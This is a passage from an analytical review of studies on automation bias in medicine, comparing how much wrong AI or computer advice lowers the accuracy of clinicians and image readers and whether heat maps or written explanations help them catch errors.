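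Both groups received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes or example images were better or worse than no explanation. The low accuracy with wrong advice is also not directly comparable with the 2021 results, because physicians in 2021 scored a point just for rejecting a wrong diagnosis, while in 2022 they also had to find the right one.

The effect of a box may depend on whether it marks a real abnormality. On the one normal radiograph, six of the 28 physicians who saw a box around a supposed pneumonia recognised that nothing was wrong, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw an example image. When the AI called a broken rib a nodule, however, six of 27 physicians found the fracture with a box and two of 31 with an example image. The numbers are tiny, but a box on a healthy lung can only suggest a disease that isn't there, whereas it could plausibly draw attention to a real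 abnormality that the AI has misnamed.

### Radiologists accepted more of everything

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that heat maps can improve diagnosis. In the study, 113 US radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed a lung lesion, an abnormal area that may be a sign of cancer. Every radiologist saw an AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 83.8 percent with heat maps and 79.1 percent without them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

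Radiologists in both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, so the whole gain came from images without lesions. The balanced accuracy implies that radiologists with heat maps correctly cleared about 77 percent of those images, compared with about 68 percent for radiologists without heat maps.

In the study, radiologists overruled 57.7 percent of the AI's wrong predictions without heat maps and 50.8 percent with them. Judging by the published performance figures, the AI was apparently wrong on just five of the 50 images, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, it is the opposite of what the researchers predicted, since they had expected heat maps to help people reject errors.

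Radiologists' acceptance of correct predictions rose more than their acceptance of wrong ones, from 72.4 to 82.1 percent. They had been overruling many correct predictions, and because the AI was right on 45 images, following it more often improved their results. At these rates, heat maps would lower the share of correct answers only if the AI were wrong on more than about 58 percent of images. Heat maps could therefore improve a hospital's results on average while making them slightly worse for a group of patients whose images the AI usually gets wrong.

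Senoner and colleagues also tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Heat maps did help these workers catch the AI's mistakes. They overruled 96.9 percent of wrong predictions with the maps and 86.4 percent without them, a statistically significant difference. The paper's discussion attributes the benefit of heat maps to better responses to both right and wrong predictions, but only the factory results support the claim about wrong predictions.

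The heat map paper suggests that people may have gained less from explanations in an earlier study because it also showed them a systematically biased AI, which could have damaged their trust. The improvement it cites from that study, 1.5 points, matches the JAMA trial's result with the standard model. If this explanation is right, seeing maps centred on bones made some clinicians doubt the good maps too. But the radiologists in the heat map experiment also had far more practice with radiographs than hospitalists do, which could explain the difference just as well.

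### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in words, which may be easier to check than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

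| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with right explanations and cases with wrong ones. In the step-by-step format, every wrong diagnosis also had a wrong explanation, so its cell has only one figure.

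Only the step-by-step format produced a gain too large to attribute to chance, with an interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. With that format, radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than with the list of five, but about as many as with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone gives no sign that the written argument itself helped radiologists spot mistakes.

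Part of the 12-point gain may also reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only the diagnosis. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where the format made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases in which to detect an effect.

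The study reports the results for wrong advice separately, but they measure how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, not how much the advice reduced accuracy. A radiologist could reach the same wrong diagnosis without the advice, especially in a hard case, and this may have happened in some of the seven cases where the list of five put a wrong diagnosis first. Comparing these radiologists' answers with those of the group without AI in the same cases would show how many of the matches the advice caused.

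Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so discourages physicians from considering others. That could explain errors in four of the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong, because the right one was missing from the list. It cannot explain errors in the other three, where the right diagnosis appeared lower on the list.

### The location without the reason

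Heat maps may fail because they show which part of an image influenced the model's output but not why. In the circuit board experiment, the location was usually enough, because a worker could look at the highlighted area and see whether a component was missing. The same check works less well on a radiograph. If a model misclassifies fluid from heart failure as pneumonia, its map will highlight the lung, where a physician would look for either condition, so the map would appear reasonable even though the diagnosis was wrong.

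*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in interviews with users of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but it did not let them evaluate how the software had reached its overall classification.

This account does not fit the JAMA trial's age-biased model. That model's heat maps highlighted bones, so the location alone should have raised doubts. The account fits the COPD model much better, because the filter that triggered a high score altered the whole radiograph, which no highlighted region could have revealed. If missing reasons were the main problem, heat maps should have helped clinicians more with the age-biased model than with the COPD model. However, only about 75 clinicians saw each of these models with heat maps, too few to detect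 anything but a large difference.

Ordinary mistakes are probably harder to detect from a heat map than these deliberate biases, because if a model is trained to find pneumonia, its map will usually highlight the lungs even when the diagnosis is wrong. Heat maps may therefore have had an unusually good chance of helping in the JAMA trial.

The trial's researchers suggested that text might describe a model's reasoning better than images, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet. But the radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step arguments still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got no explanation. They were diagnosing unfamiliar published cases, though, and it may be harder to find the flaw in a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis than in a plain statement that a pneumonia score depends on the patient's age.

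### Do clinicians know how to read a heat map?

Nearly 67 percent of the clinicians in the JAMA trial did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reports. A clinician who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut may assume that a patch of colour over the spine is a harmless software quirk, or that the model has detected something real. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

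The small average benefit is compatible with a larger one among the third of clinicians who knew about bias. If only those clinicians used the maps to reject biased scores, an average gain of 2.3 points would mean a gain of about seven points for them and none for the rest. Comparing the maps' effect in the two groups would test this, although clinicians who know about bias may also differ in other ways, such as their interest in technology.

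The Hospitalist lists as one limitation that the trial focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the explanations better. Radiologists seem the most likely to, but heat maps did not help them overrule wrong predictions in the lesion experiment. Their training in reading radiographs should make it easier to check a highlighted spot, but it does not teach them how a neural network arrives at a score.

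Researchers could test this account by teaching a random half of the clinicians what a map centred on bones means, then showing everyone the same biased predictions. They could also ask clinicians to describe what each map highlights before making a diagnosis. If clinicians who correctly said that a map highlighted bones still accepted the pneumonia score, misreading the map could not be the reason.

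### Explanations that make advice more convincing

An explanation may also make advice look better supported without helping physicians judge whether it is correct. The results for the radiologists who looked for lung lesions largely fit this possibility. Heat maps raised their agreement with correct predictions from 72.4 to 82.1 percent and with incorrect ones from 42.3 to 49.2 percent. The difference between the two rates, which reflects how well the radiologists distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones, barely changed, from 30 to 33 percentage points.

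In the 2022 experiment with boxes and example images, physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers called this "simple trust" and interpreted it as relying on the advice without checking it. Their measure divides agreement by the time spent on the advice, so it partly reflects that a box takes less time to inspect than a second radiograph. Physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so if the boxes made them less critical, they did not seem to notice.

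Studies have found mixed evidence that explanations increase clinicians' stated trust in AI. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two others found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In the 2023 radiograph study by Gaube and colleagues, internists and emergency physicians rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher than unannotated advice on a seven-point scale, but their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed.

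*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that clinicians had less trust in software that showed how much each symptom or sign had contributed to its prediction than in the Centor score, a simple checklist long used for sore throats. This comparison did not include the same AI without an explanation, so clinicians may just have trusted the familiar checklist more.

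Explanations can also raise trust largely regardless of whether the reasons are good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more when its reasons overlapped more with their own (correlation 0.087). That analysis covered only images on which the clinician and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, and clinicians may look at the reasons more closely when they disagree.

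The JAMA trial provides some evidence against this account. If heat maps had made biased scores much more convincing, clinicians who saw the maps should have lost more accuracy than those who didn't, but they lost slightly less. The interval extends only to an additional loss of about 2.7 points. The maps could still have had offsetting effects, leading some clinicians to reject a score because the map highlighted bones and others to accept it because the software seemed able to show its evidence.

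Researchers could separate these effects with a sham explanation. They could give clinicians the same wrong pneumonia score with no map, with the model's real map, or with a sham map, a patch drawn over the lung regardless of what the model had used. If clinicians accepted the score more often with the sham map than with no map, they would be responding to the mere presence of a map. If they accepted it less often with the real map than with the sham, they would be paying at least some attention to what the map showed.

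## How do these losses compare with those of radiologists and other image readers?

Image readers have often lost more accuracy from incorrect AI advice than the 10 or 11 percentage points that hospital clinicians lost in the respiratory failure studies. Compared with unaided reading, accuracy fell by about 18 points in a study of brain scans and by 25 to 33 points in one of chest radiographs. The largest losses, up to 60 points for mammograms, were measured against accuracy with correct advice, so they also include the benefit of correct advice. The rest of the difference between image readers and hospital clinicians is probably due more to the tasks and the design of the experiments than to the readers' specialty.

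### Mammograms with the wrong category

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where higher assessment categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

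Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade than the others, part of each gap would be due to the images rather than the advice.

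No one graded the mammograms without suggestions, so it is unknown how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* nevertheless describes these results as falls in accuracy and concludes that experience weakened the effect. The gap between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions did shrink with experience. But with right suggestions, the least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced, perhaps because they copied the answer. If the least experienced would have been right 40 percent of the time alone, and the most experienced 75 percent, then wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 20 points for the least experienced and 30 points for the most experienced.

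In a newer mammography study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw such a recommendation after their own reading changed a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, or 33.9 percent. The loss of accuracy could therefore have been nearly 34 points.

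When the recommendation came first, radiologists followed it in 36.1 percent of the altered cases. This figure is less informative about harm because some radiologists would have chosen the same wrong category without the recommendation.

Heat maps roughly halved both rates, which conflicts with the JAMA trial's finding of little or no benefit. However, the session with heat maps came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The effect was also smaller after adjustment. For advice shown first, heat maps cut the odds of following it by about 62 percent in the raw counts, but by 44 percent in the researchers' statistical model.

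### Lung cancers and brain aneurysms

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, measured the loss against a baseline without AI. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest radiographs called for a follow-up CT scan, first without AI, then again in three sessions with staged AI results, at least a month apart. The staged results were wrong for 12 patients, labeling eight without cancer as abnormal and four with lung cancer as normal. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who had partly seen through the cover story.

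For the four patients with cancer, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7 percent without AI to between 20.7 and 33.0 percent with wrong AI results, depending on the session. For the eight patients without cancer, the false alarm rate rose from 51.4 percent to between 80.5 and 86.0 percent. Weighting these rates by the number of patients gives an accuracy of about 65 percent without AI and 32 to 39 percent with wrong AI results.

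The radiologists' unaided figure is close to the 63 percent that hospital clinicians achieved on the 28 hard items in the follow-up study, so a different starting point cannot explain why the radiologists lost roughly three times as much as the clinicians. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five people and about 60 readings in each session. The 95 percent confidence interval for the radiologists' unaided false alarm rate runs from 19 to 82 percent.

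The three AI sessions differed in what the radiologists were told about the patient's file. False alarms were more common when they believed the AI result would stay on file (86.0 percent) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5 percent). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded result seemed safer in case of a lawsuit. This complicates Dratsch's recommendation, in a Radiological Society of North America news release, to make users feel accountable for their decisions. If accountability means having to explain a disagreement with the software, it could make users more reluctant to disagree.

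In the last session, a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called a radiograph abnormal. Radiologists missed the four cancers 20.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent in the similar session without boxes, although none of those four radiographs had a box. The researchers think that boxes on other images may have left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, since this session always came last.

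The loss was smaller in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, arterial bulges that can burst, on magnetic resonance scans of 20 patients, with and without AI. The AI falsely marked some harmless variations, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small vessel branches off. Readers rated 62 percent of these cases as unremarkable without AI and 44 percent with the false marks, a drop of about 18 points.

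Inexperienced readers accounted for most of the drop in "unremarkable" ratings. They gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only seven with it, while moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14 and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the three groups were almost equal without AI, this is better evidence that experience protects readers than the mammography experiment provides. But there were only 30 readings per group, and "unremarkable" was the lowest rating on a scale, so a reader who moved up one step may still have thought an aneurysm unlikely.

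### A commercial system's real mistakes

Researchers had written or altered the wrong advice in all but the aneurysm study. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the real mistakes of a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 mammograms on which it had raised a false alarm.

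For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. For the AI's false alarms, the median share of women they correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. Averaging the two gives about 46 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, a loss of seven points. This average is rough because it combines medians, but the loss is no larger than that among hospital clinicians, whose figure also combined false alarms and false reassurances.

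Readers may have become less willing to recall women for further tests, which could explain both changes. The AI may have caused this by making unmarked areas seem safe. Even some of its false alarms may have been reassuring, because the system marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. One could test for a general reluctance to recall by checking whether readers also missed more of the cancers that the AI marked correctly, as they should have if they were reluctant to recall anyone.

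Eye tracking offers some evidence that readers searched less. On cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced effort. But fixations fell by only six percent while detections fell by almost half, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

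Earlier software had a similar effect. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21 percent of its users' answers identified the cancer, compared with 46 percent of answers from readers without it. The two groups had different readers, so part of the 25-point difference could reflect their skill.

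### Wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

A study that long predates today's AI also found a loss of around ten points. Many electrocardiographs print a computer's interpretation next to the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 residents, physicians training in internal medicine, read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's interpretation. When the interpretation was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 57 to 48 percent.

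A wrong computer reading of an electrocardiogram can also affect treatment without changing the physician's own reading. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed one electrocardiogram to 105 internal and emergency medicine residents. The wrong computer reading did not measurably change the residents' own readings, but 30 percent of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even among residents who agreed the electrocardiogram showed ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the figures were 54 and 25 percent. Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies of interpretation alone underestimate the harm. Their experiment used only one electrocardiogram, but hospital clinicians in the respiratory failure follow-up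 also lost slightly more accuracy in treatment than in diagnosis.

### The studies side by side

The first accuracy figure in each row is for the comparison condition and the second is for wrong advice. Some figures were calculated from published counts or rates.

| Study | Readers and task | Source of wrong advice | Comparison | Accuracy | Loss against baseline (points) | Right-wrong gap (points) |
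|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA trial, 2023 | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Deliberately biased models | No AI | 73% / 62% | 11 | |
| Jabbour and colleagues, follow-up study | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Model's own mistakes | No AI | 63% / 53% | 10 | |
| Tsai and colleagues | Residents, electrocardiograms | Wrong computer readings | No computer reading | 57% / 48% | 9 | |
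| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians, exam questions | Language model's own mistakes | Own first answer | 52% / 34% | 18 | |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Nine readers, brain scans | False AI marks | No AI | 62% / 44% | 18 | |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Five radiologists, lung cancer | Written by researchers | No AI | 65% / 32% to 39% | 25 to 33 | |
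| Alberdi and colleagues | Mammogram readers, unmarked cancers | Software's missed cancers | Other readers without software | 46% / 21% | 25 | |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | Ten mammogram readers | Commercial AI's own mistakes | No AI | 71% / 39% | 32 | |
| Taib and colleagues, false alarms | Ten mammogram readers | Commercial AI's own mistakes | No AI | 21% / 39% | 18-point gain | |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Six radiologists, mammograms | AI advice altered by one category | Own first reading | Not reported | Up to 34 | |
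| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Radiologists, mammograms | Purported AI | Right advice | 80% / 20% | | 60 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Radiologists, mammograms | Purported AI | Right advice | 82% / 46% | | 37 |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Radiologists, chest radiographs | Written by experts | Right advice | 90% / 50% | | 40 |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | IM/EM physicians, chest radiographs | Written by experts | Right advice | 75% / 38% | | 38 |
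| Boxes and example images, 2022 | Radiologists and IM/EM physicians, chest radiographs | Purported AI | Right advice | 85% to 93% / 24% to 26% | | 59 to 69 |
| Qazi and colleagues | AI-trained physicians, written cases | Planted errors in half the cases | Right advice in all cases | 85% / 73% | | 14 (adjusted, all cases) |

### How much the comparison with right advice adds

A simple model shows how the two measures are related. Suppose that a share *f* of readers adopt any advice they see, and the others answer as they would have alone, with a chance *b* of being right. Accuracy is then (1 − *f*) × *b* with wrong advice and *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b* with right advice, so

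loss against baseline = *f* × *b*

right-wrong gap = *f*

The gap between accuracy with correct advice and accuracy with incorrect advice is larger than the loss from incorrect advice, unless readers would always be right without advice. If 63 percent of readers would be right alone and 16 percent adopted the advice, incorrect advice would lower accuracy by ten points and correct advice would raise it by six, a gap of 16 points. This fits the follow-up study of hospital clinicians, in which sound predictions raised accuracy by six points and wrong ones lowered it by ten, although the gain and the loss came from different items.

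A gap of 16 points is still much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammography experiment, so comparing wrong advice with right advice explains only part of the difference. For the studies with a baseline, the same model gives the rate at which readers adopted wrong advice as the loss divided by the unaided accuracy. That rate was about 29 percent in the aneurysm study and 39 to 51 percent in the lung cancer study. It was 16 percent for the residents reading electrocardiograms, who were no easier to mislead than the hospital clinicians.

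### An image with little else to go on

The hospital clinicians had a history, a physical examination and laboratory results to compare with the model's scores. Bernstein's radiologists had a single frontal radiograph and no history. Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why this matters:

odds of disease after advice = odds before advice × strength of advice

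Suppose a tool is right four times out of five, whether or not the patient has the disease. A positive result is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (0.8/0.2), so it should multiply the odds of disease by four. A radiologist with an ambiguous image might put the odds at 1 to 2 (33 percent). A false alarm would raise them to 2 to 1 (67 percent), and the radiologist would diagnose the disease. A hospital clinician whose patient also had reassuring blood tests might start at 1 to 8 (11 percent). The same false alarm would raise the odds only to 1 to 2 (33 percent), which is not enough for a diagnosis.

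Both physicians in this example weigh the advice correctly, but only one makes a mistake. Some of the loss in image studies may therefore be unavoidable when readers use generally good advice, especially if researchers tell them that the tool performs well, as Bernstein and colleagues did.

Image readers also have to find the evidence. A written vignette includes the abnormal blood test result, but an image reader can miss a small cancer if the software draws attention elsewhere. Researchers could test how much the missing context matters by giving radiologists the same images and wrong advice, and giving a random half of the radiologists a full clinical history as well.

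### One answer or three ratings

Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to judge each condition separately, so a clinician could accept a false pneumonia score and still diagnose heart failure correctly. A radiologist assigns each mammogram only one category, so accepting a wrong category excludes the correct one.

The scale also affects how far advice must move someone before researchers count an error. If a hospital clinician would have rated pneumonia at 20 out of 100 but rates it at 45 after seeing a high score, the answer still counts as right because the cut-off is 50. In the mammography experiment, a shift of one category was enough to make an answer wrong.

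Scoring can also greatly change the result. On the same eight chest radiographs, the gap was 38 to 40 points in 2021, when physicians only had to reject a wrong diagnosis, and 59 to 69 points in 2022, when they also had to find the right one. The participants differed and the 2022 advice came with explanations, so scoring may not account for the whole increase.

Lucky guesses can also inflate the loss on yes-or-no questions. Someone with no idea of the answer will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time when choosing among five equally likely categories. If they follow wrong advice instead of guessing, their accuracy drops by 50 percentage points on the yes-or-no question and by 20 on the five-way choice, even though they were equally willing to follow the advice. This difference doesn't explain why Bernstein's radiologists lost more than the hospital clinicians,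 because both groups' answers amounted to yes or no for each condition.

### Choice of cases and share of wrong advice

Researchers who write the incorrect AI advice themselves also choose which cases receive it. Gaube and colleagues included cases with findings in places that physicians often overlook, and the gap was especially large for those. Bernstein and colleagues say they manipulated cases that radiologists were likely to get right, and argue that the harm would therefore be larger in practice. Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers, which fits this argument, but they raised a false alarm for about half of the eight patients without cancer, which fits it poorly. Easy cases could also make the loss look larger instead of smaller, because radiologists start with more correct answers to lose.

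The proportion of wrong advice ranged from 13 percent in the lung cancer study to 30 percent in the main part of the mammography experiment and 47 percent in the study with the commercial system. In the follow-up with hospital clinicians, about 21 percent of the model's predictions were potentially harmful. Readers who rarely see an error have less reason to become suspicious, which may help explain the large loss in the lung cancer study. But a high error rate doesn't necessarily make readers suspicious, since those using the commercial system missed many cancers even though it was wrong in nearly half the cases. These readers were not told the answers, and nothing alerts a reader when the software misses a cancer.

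The order of right and wrong advice could matter as much as the proportion. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, so their radiologists had some reason to trust the system before its first error. The hospital clinicians saw only six cases with AI, in random order, so the first prediction they saw could be wrong.

Most of the image studies were also very small. With five to ten readers, only a large loss is likely to be statistically significant, and journals may be less likely to publish small studies that find no significant loss. Published losses from such studies could therefore be too high on average. The two respiratory failure trials, with 457 and 259 clinicians, could detect much smaller losses.

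### Does specialty matter?

The best comparison is the 2021 radiograph experiment, in which radiologists and IM/EM physicians read the same cases with the same advice. The gap was 40 points for radiologists and 38 for IM/EM physicians, and radiologists accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions. These results don't suggest that radiologists are unusually easy to mislead.

The IM/EM physicians' result is more informative because they had broadly the same training as most of the hospital clinicians in the respiratory failure studies. The comparable gap in those studies was about 16 points. It was more than twice as large when the IM/EM physicians judged a radiograph with one suggested diagnosis, most likely because the task and the scoring were different.

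However, equal gaps don't prove that the losses were equal, because radiologists would probably have been right more often without advice and so had more correct answers to lose.

Research on other kinds of images also suggests that the quality of the advice matters more than who receives it. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) showed wound photographs to 223 physicians and nurses, who judged whether moisture had softened the skin. Correct recommendations raised accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it. According to a summary by *Human-AI Coevolution*, the AI influenced decisions more than the clinicians' characteristics did. The summary also gives a tenfold increase in accuracy with correct advice, but this probably refers to the odds of a right answer, since accuracy itself could rise tenfold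 only from a baseline of 10 percent or less.

Clinicians do not always follow wrong advice on images. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which non-experts deferred to a language model's wrong diagnoses, while clinicians caught its errors. Knowledge of the particular task may protect people better than a medical qualification alone. That would also fit the aneurysm study, in which very experienced readers did not change their ratings when the AI raised a false alarm.

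## How far do these results carry over to real wards?

Clinicians on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how a patient responds to treatment. These chances to notice a mistake should make wrong AI advice less harmful than it was in the surveys, but haste, fear of blame and long familiarity with a tool could make it more harmful. Nobody yet knows which of these influences are stronger with real patients. In the closest simulation, intensive care physicians stopped 83 percent of unsafe recommendations, but these were extreme doses that may have been unusually easy to recognise.

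### Do clinicians treat patients as they treat vignettes?

Evidence on whether vignettes reflect real practice is mixed. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* cites work by Peabody and colleagues, who concluded that vignettes measure the quality of care better than chart abstraction, which grades clinicians from patients' records. But *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, a study of rural clinics in poorer countries, cites growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would for hypothetical ones. This second finding suggests that vignettes measure clinicians' knowledge better than their actual practice.

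This weakness partly cancels out in the respiratory failure studies, because clinicians diagnosed vignettes both with and without AI. If they were equally thorough with and without it, the measured difference would still be about right. But if they checked the AI's scores more carefully than they would on a busy ward, the studies underestimate the loss.

*Surveys in clinical research* notes that most of the evidence supporting vignettes comes from low-risk conditions, whereas acute respiratory failure is high-risk. The paper suggests that electronic vignettes and cases taken from real patients may reduce this problem, and the follow-up study used both.

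### Twenty minutes online

The clinicians in the follow-up study typically spent about 20 minutes on nine cases and received a $50 gift card. About nine in ten worked at university hospitals. Jabbour and colleagues asked them to treat each case as a real encounter, but acknowledged that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients.

Twenty minutes for nine cases is little more than two minutes each, including the instructions. The survey itself may therefore have put clinicians under some time pressure, and with longer to think they might have rejected more of the wrong scores. But on a ward they also have other patients waiting. In *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, the editorial that accompanied the JAMA trial, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) expected the usual time pressures of clinical work to make the errors worse. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare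 research and quality, likewise associates automation bias with time pressure and a high workload. The experimental evidence is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

Responsibility for a patient could also either weaken or strengthen the effect of incorrect advice. It gives clinicians a strong reason to check a doubtful score, but makes disagreeing with the software riskier for them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool flags as probable cancer. A specialist who overrules the tool has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool was right. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Somewhat similarly, the radiologists in the lung cancer study raised slightly more false alarms when they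 believed the AI's result would stay on file.

Further tests should correct false alarms more often than false reassurances. In the pneumothorax study by Cırıl and colleagues, AI alerts led emergency physicians to order a CT scan for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. All of the AI's output was correct, but physicians would presumably order scans after some false alarms too. A clear scan would then correct the diagnosis, though it would add radiation and delay. A falsely low score gives physicians no reason to order a test, and might even lead them to cancel one. Clinicians also often have to treat a breathless patient before test results arrive.

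### Months with the same tool

The clinicians in the follow-up study saw only six cases with AI, half of which contained an error. A tool that seldom makes mistakes may be harder to supervise, because people tend to monitor reliable systems less closely. AHRQ also warns that clinicians who depend on AI for a long time may lose some of their ability to work without it, which would make it harder for them to recognise a wrong suggestion.

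Experience could also teach clinicians where a tool fails. In the follow-up study, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by nine points among clinicians who had used decision support software before and by 12 points among the rest. This is weak evidence that experience protects them, because the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Only four of the 78 said they used such software for at least half of their patients, so almost no one in the study relied on it daily.

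Physicians also need to find out about mistakes to learn from them. A physician who wrongly gives diuretics may notice within hours that the patient isn't improving. But if the patient receives antibiotics, diuretics and steroids together and improves, the physician can't tell from the improvement which drug was needed and may never discover that the software was wrong.

### When the chart reviewers are wrong

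The same uncertainty affects the reference diagnoses, because even a complete medical record can't always show which of several treatments worked. Errors in these diagnoses matter especially for the 28 predictions that the follow-up study classed as potentially harmful, because the researchers chose nearly all of them for disagreeing with the reference. If the reference was wrong, the model was right, and the study counted a clinician's correct decision to follow it as a mistake.

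For example, suppose that clinicians moved ten points towards the model's answer on all 28 items, and that the reference was wrong on one in five of them. The study would record a loss of ten points, but the true loss would be

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points

The moderate agreement between reviewers in the group's earlier patient set suggests that some of the reference diagnoses were wrong, but nobody knows how many.

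Another weakness is that a treatment counted as correct only if the reference diagnosis called for it. A clinician who starts antibiotics while waiting for test results may be acting sensibly, but this would count as an error if the reviewers later decided that the patient did not have pneumonia.

### How many errors cancel the benefit?

A hospital has to weigh the harm from wrong predictions against the benefit of right ones. If a share *e* of predictions is wrong, right predictions raise accuracy by *G* points and wrong ones lower it by *L* points, the average change is

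(1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*

On average, the software improves accuracy when its share of errors, *e*, is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), lowers accuracy when *e* is above that value, and makes no difference when the two are equal.

The table applies this formula to the follow-up study's results. The break-even shares and net changes are calculated here from the published accuracy figures; the researchers did not report them. The last column uses the study's share of potentially harmful predictions, 28 of 135, or about 21 percent.

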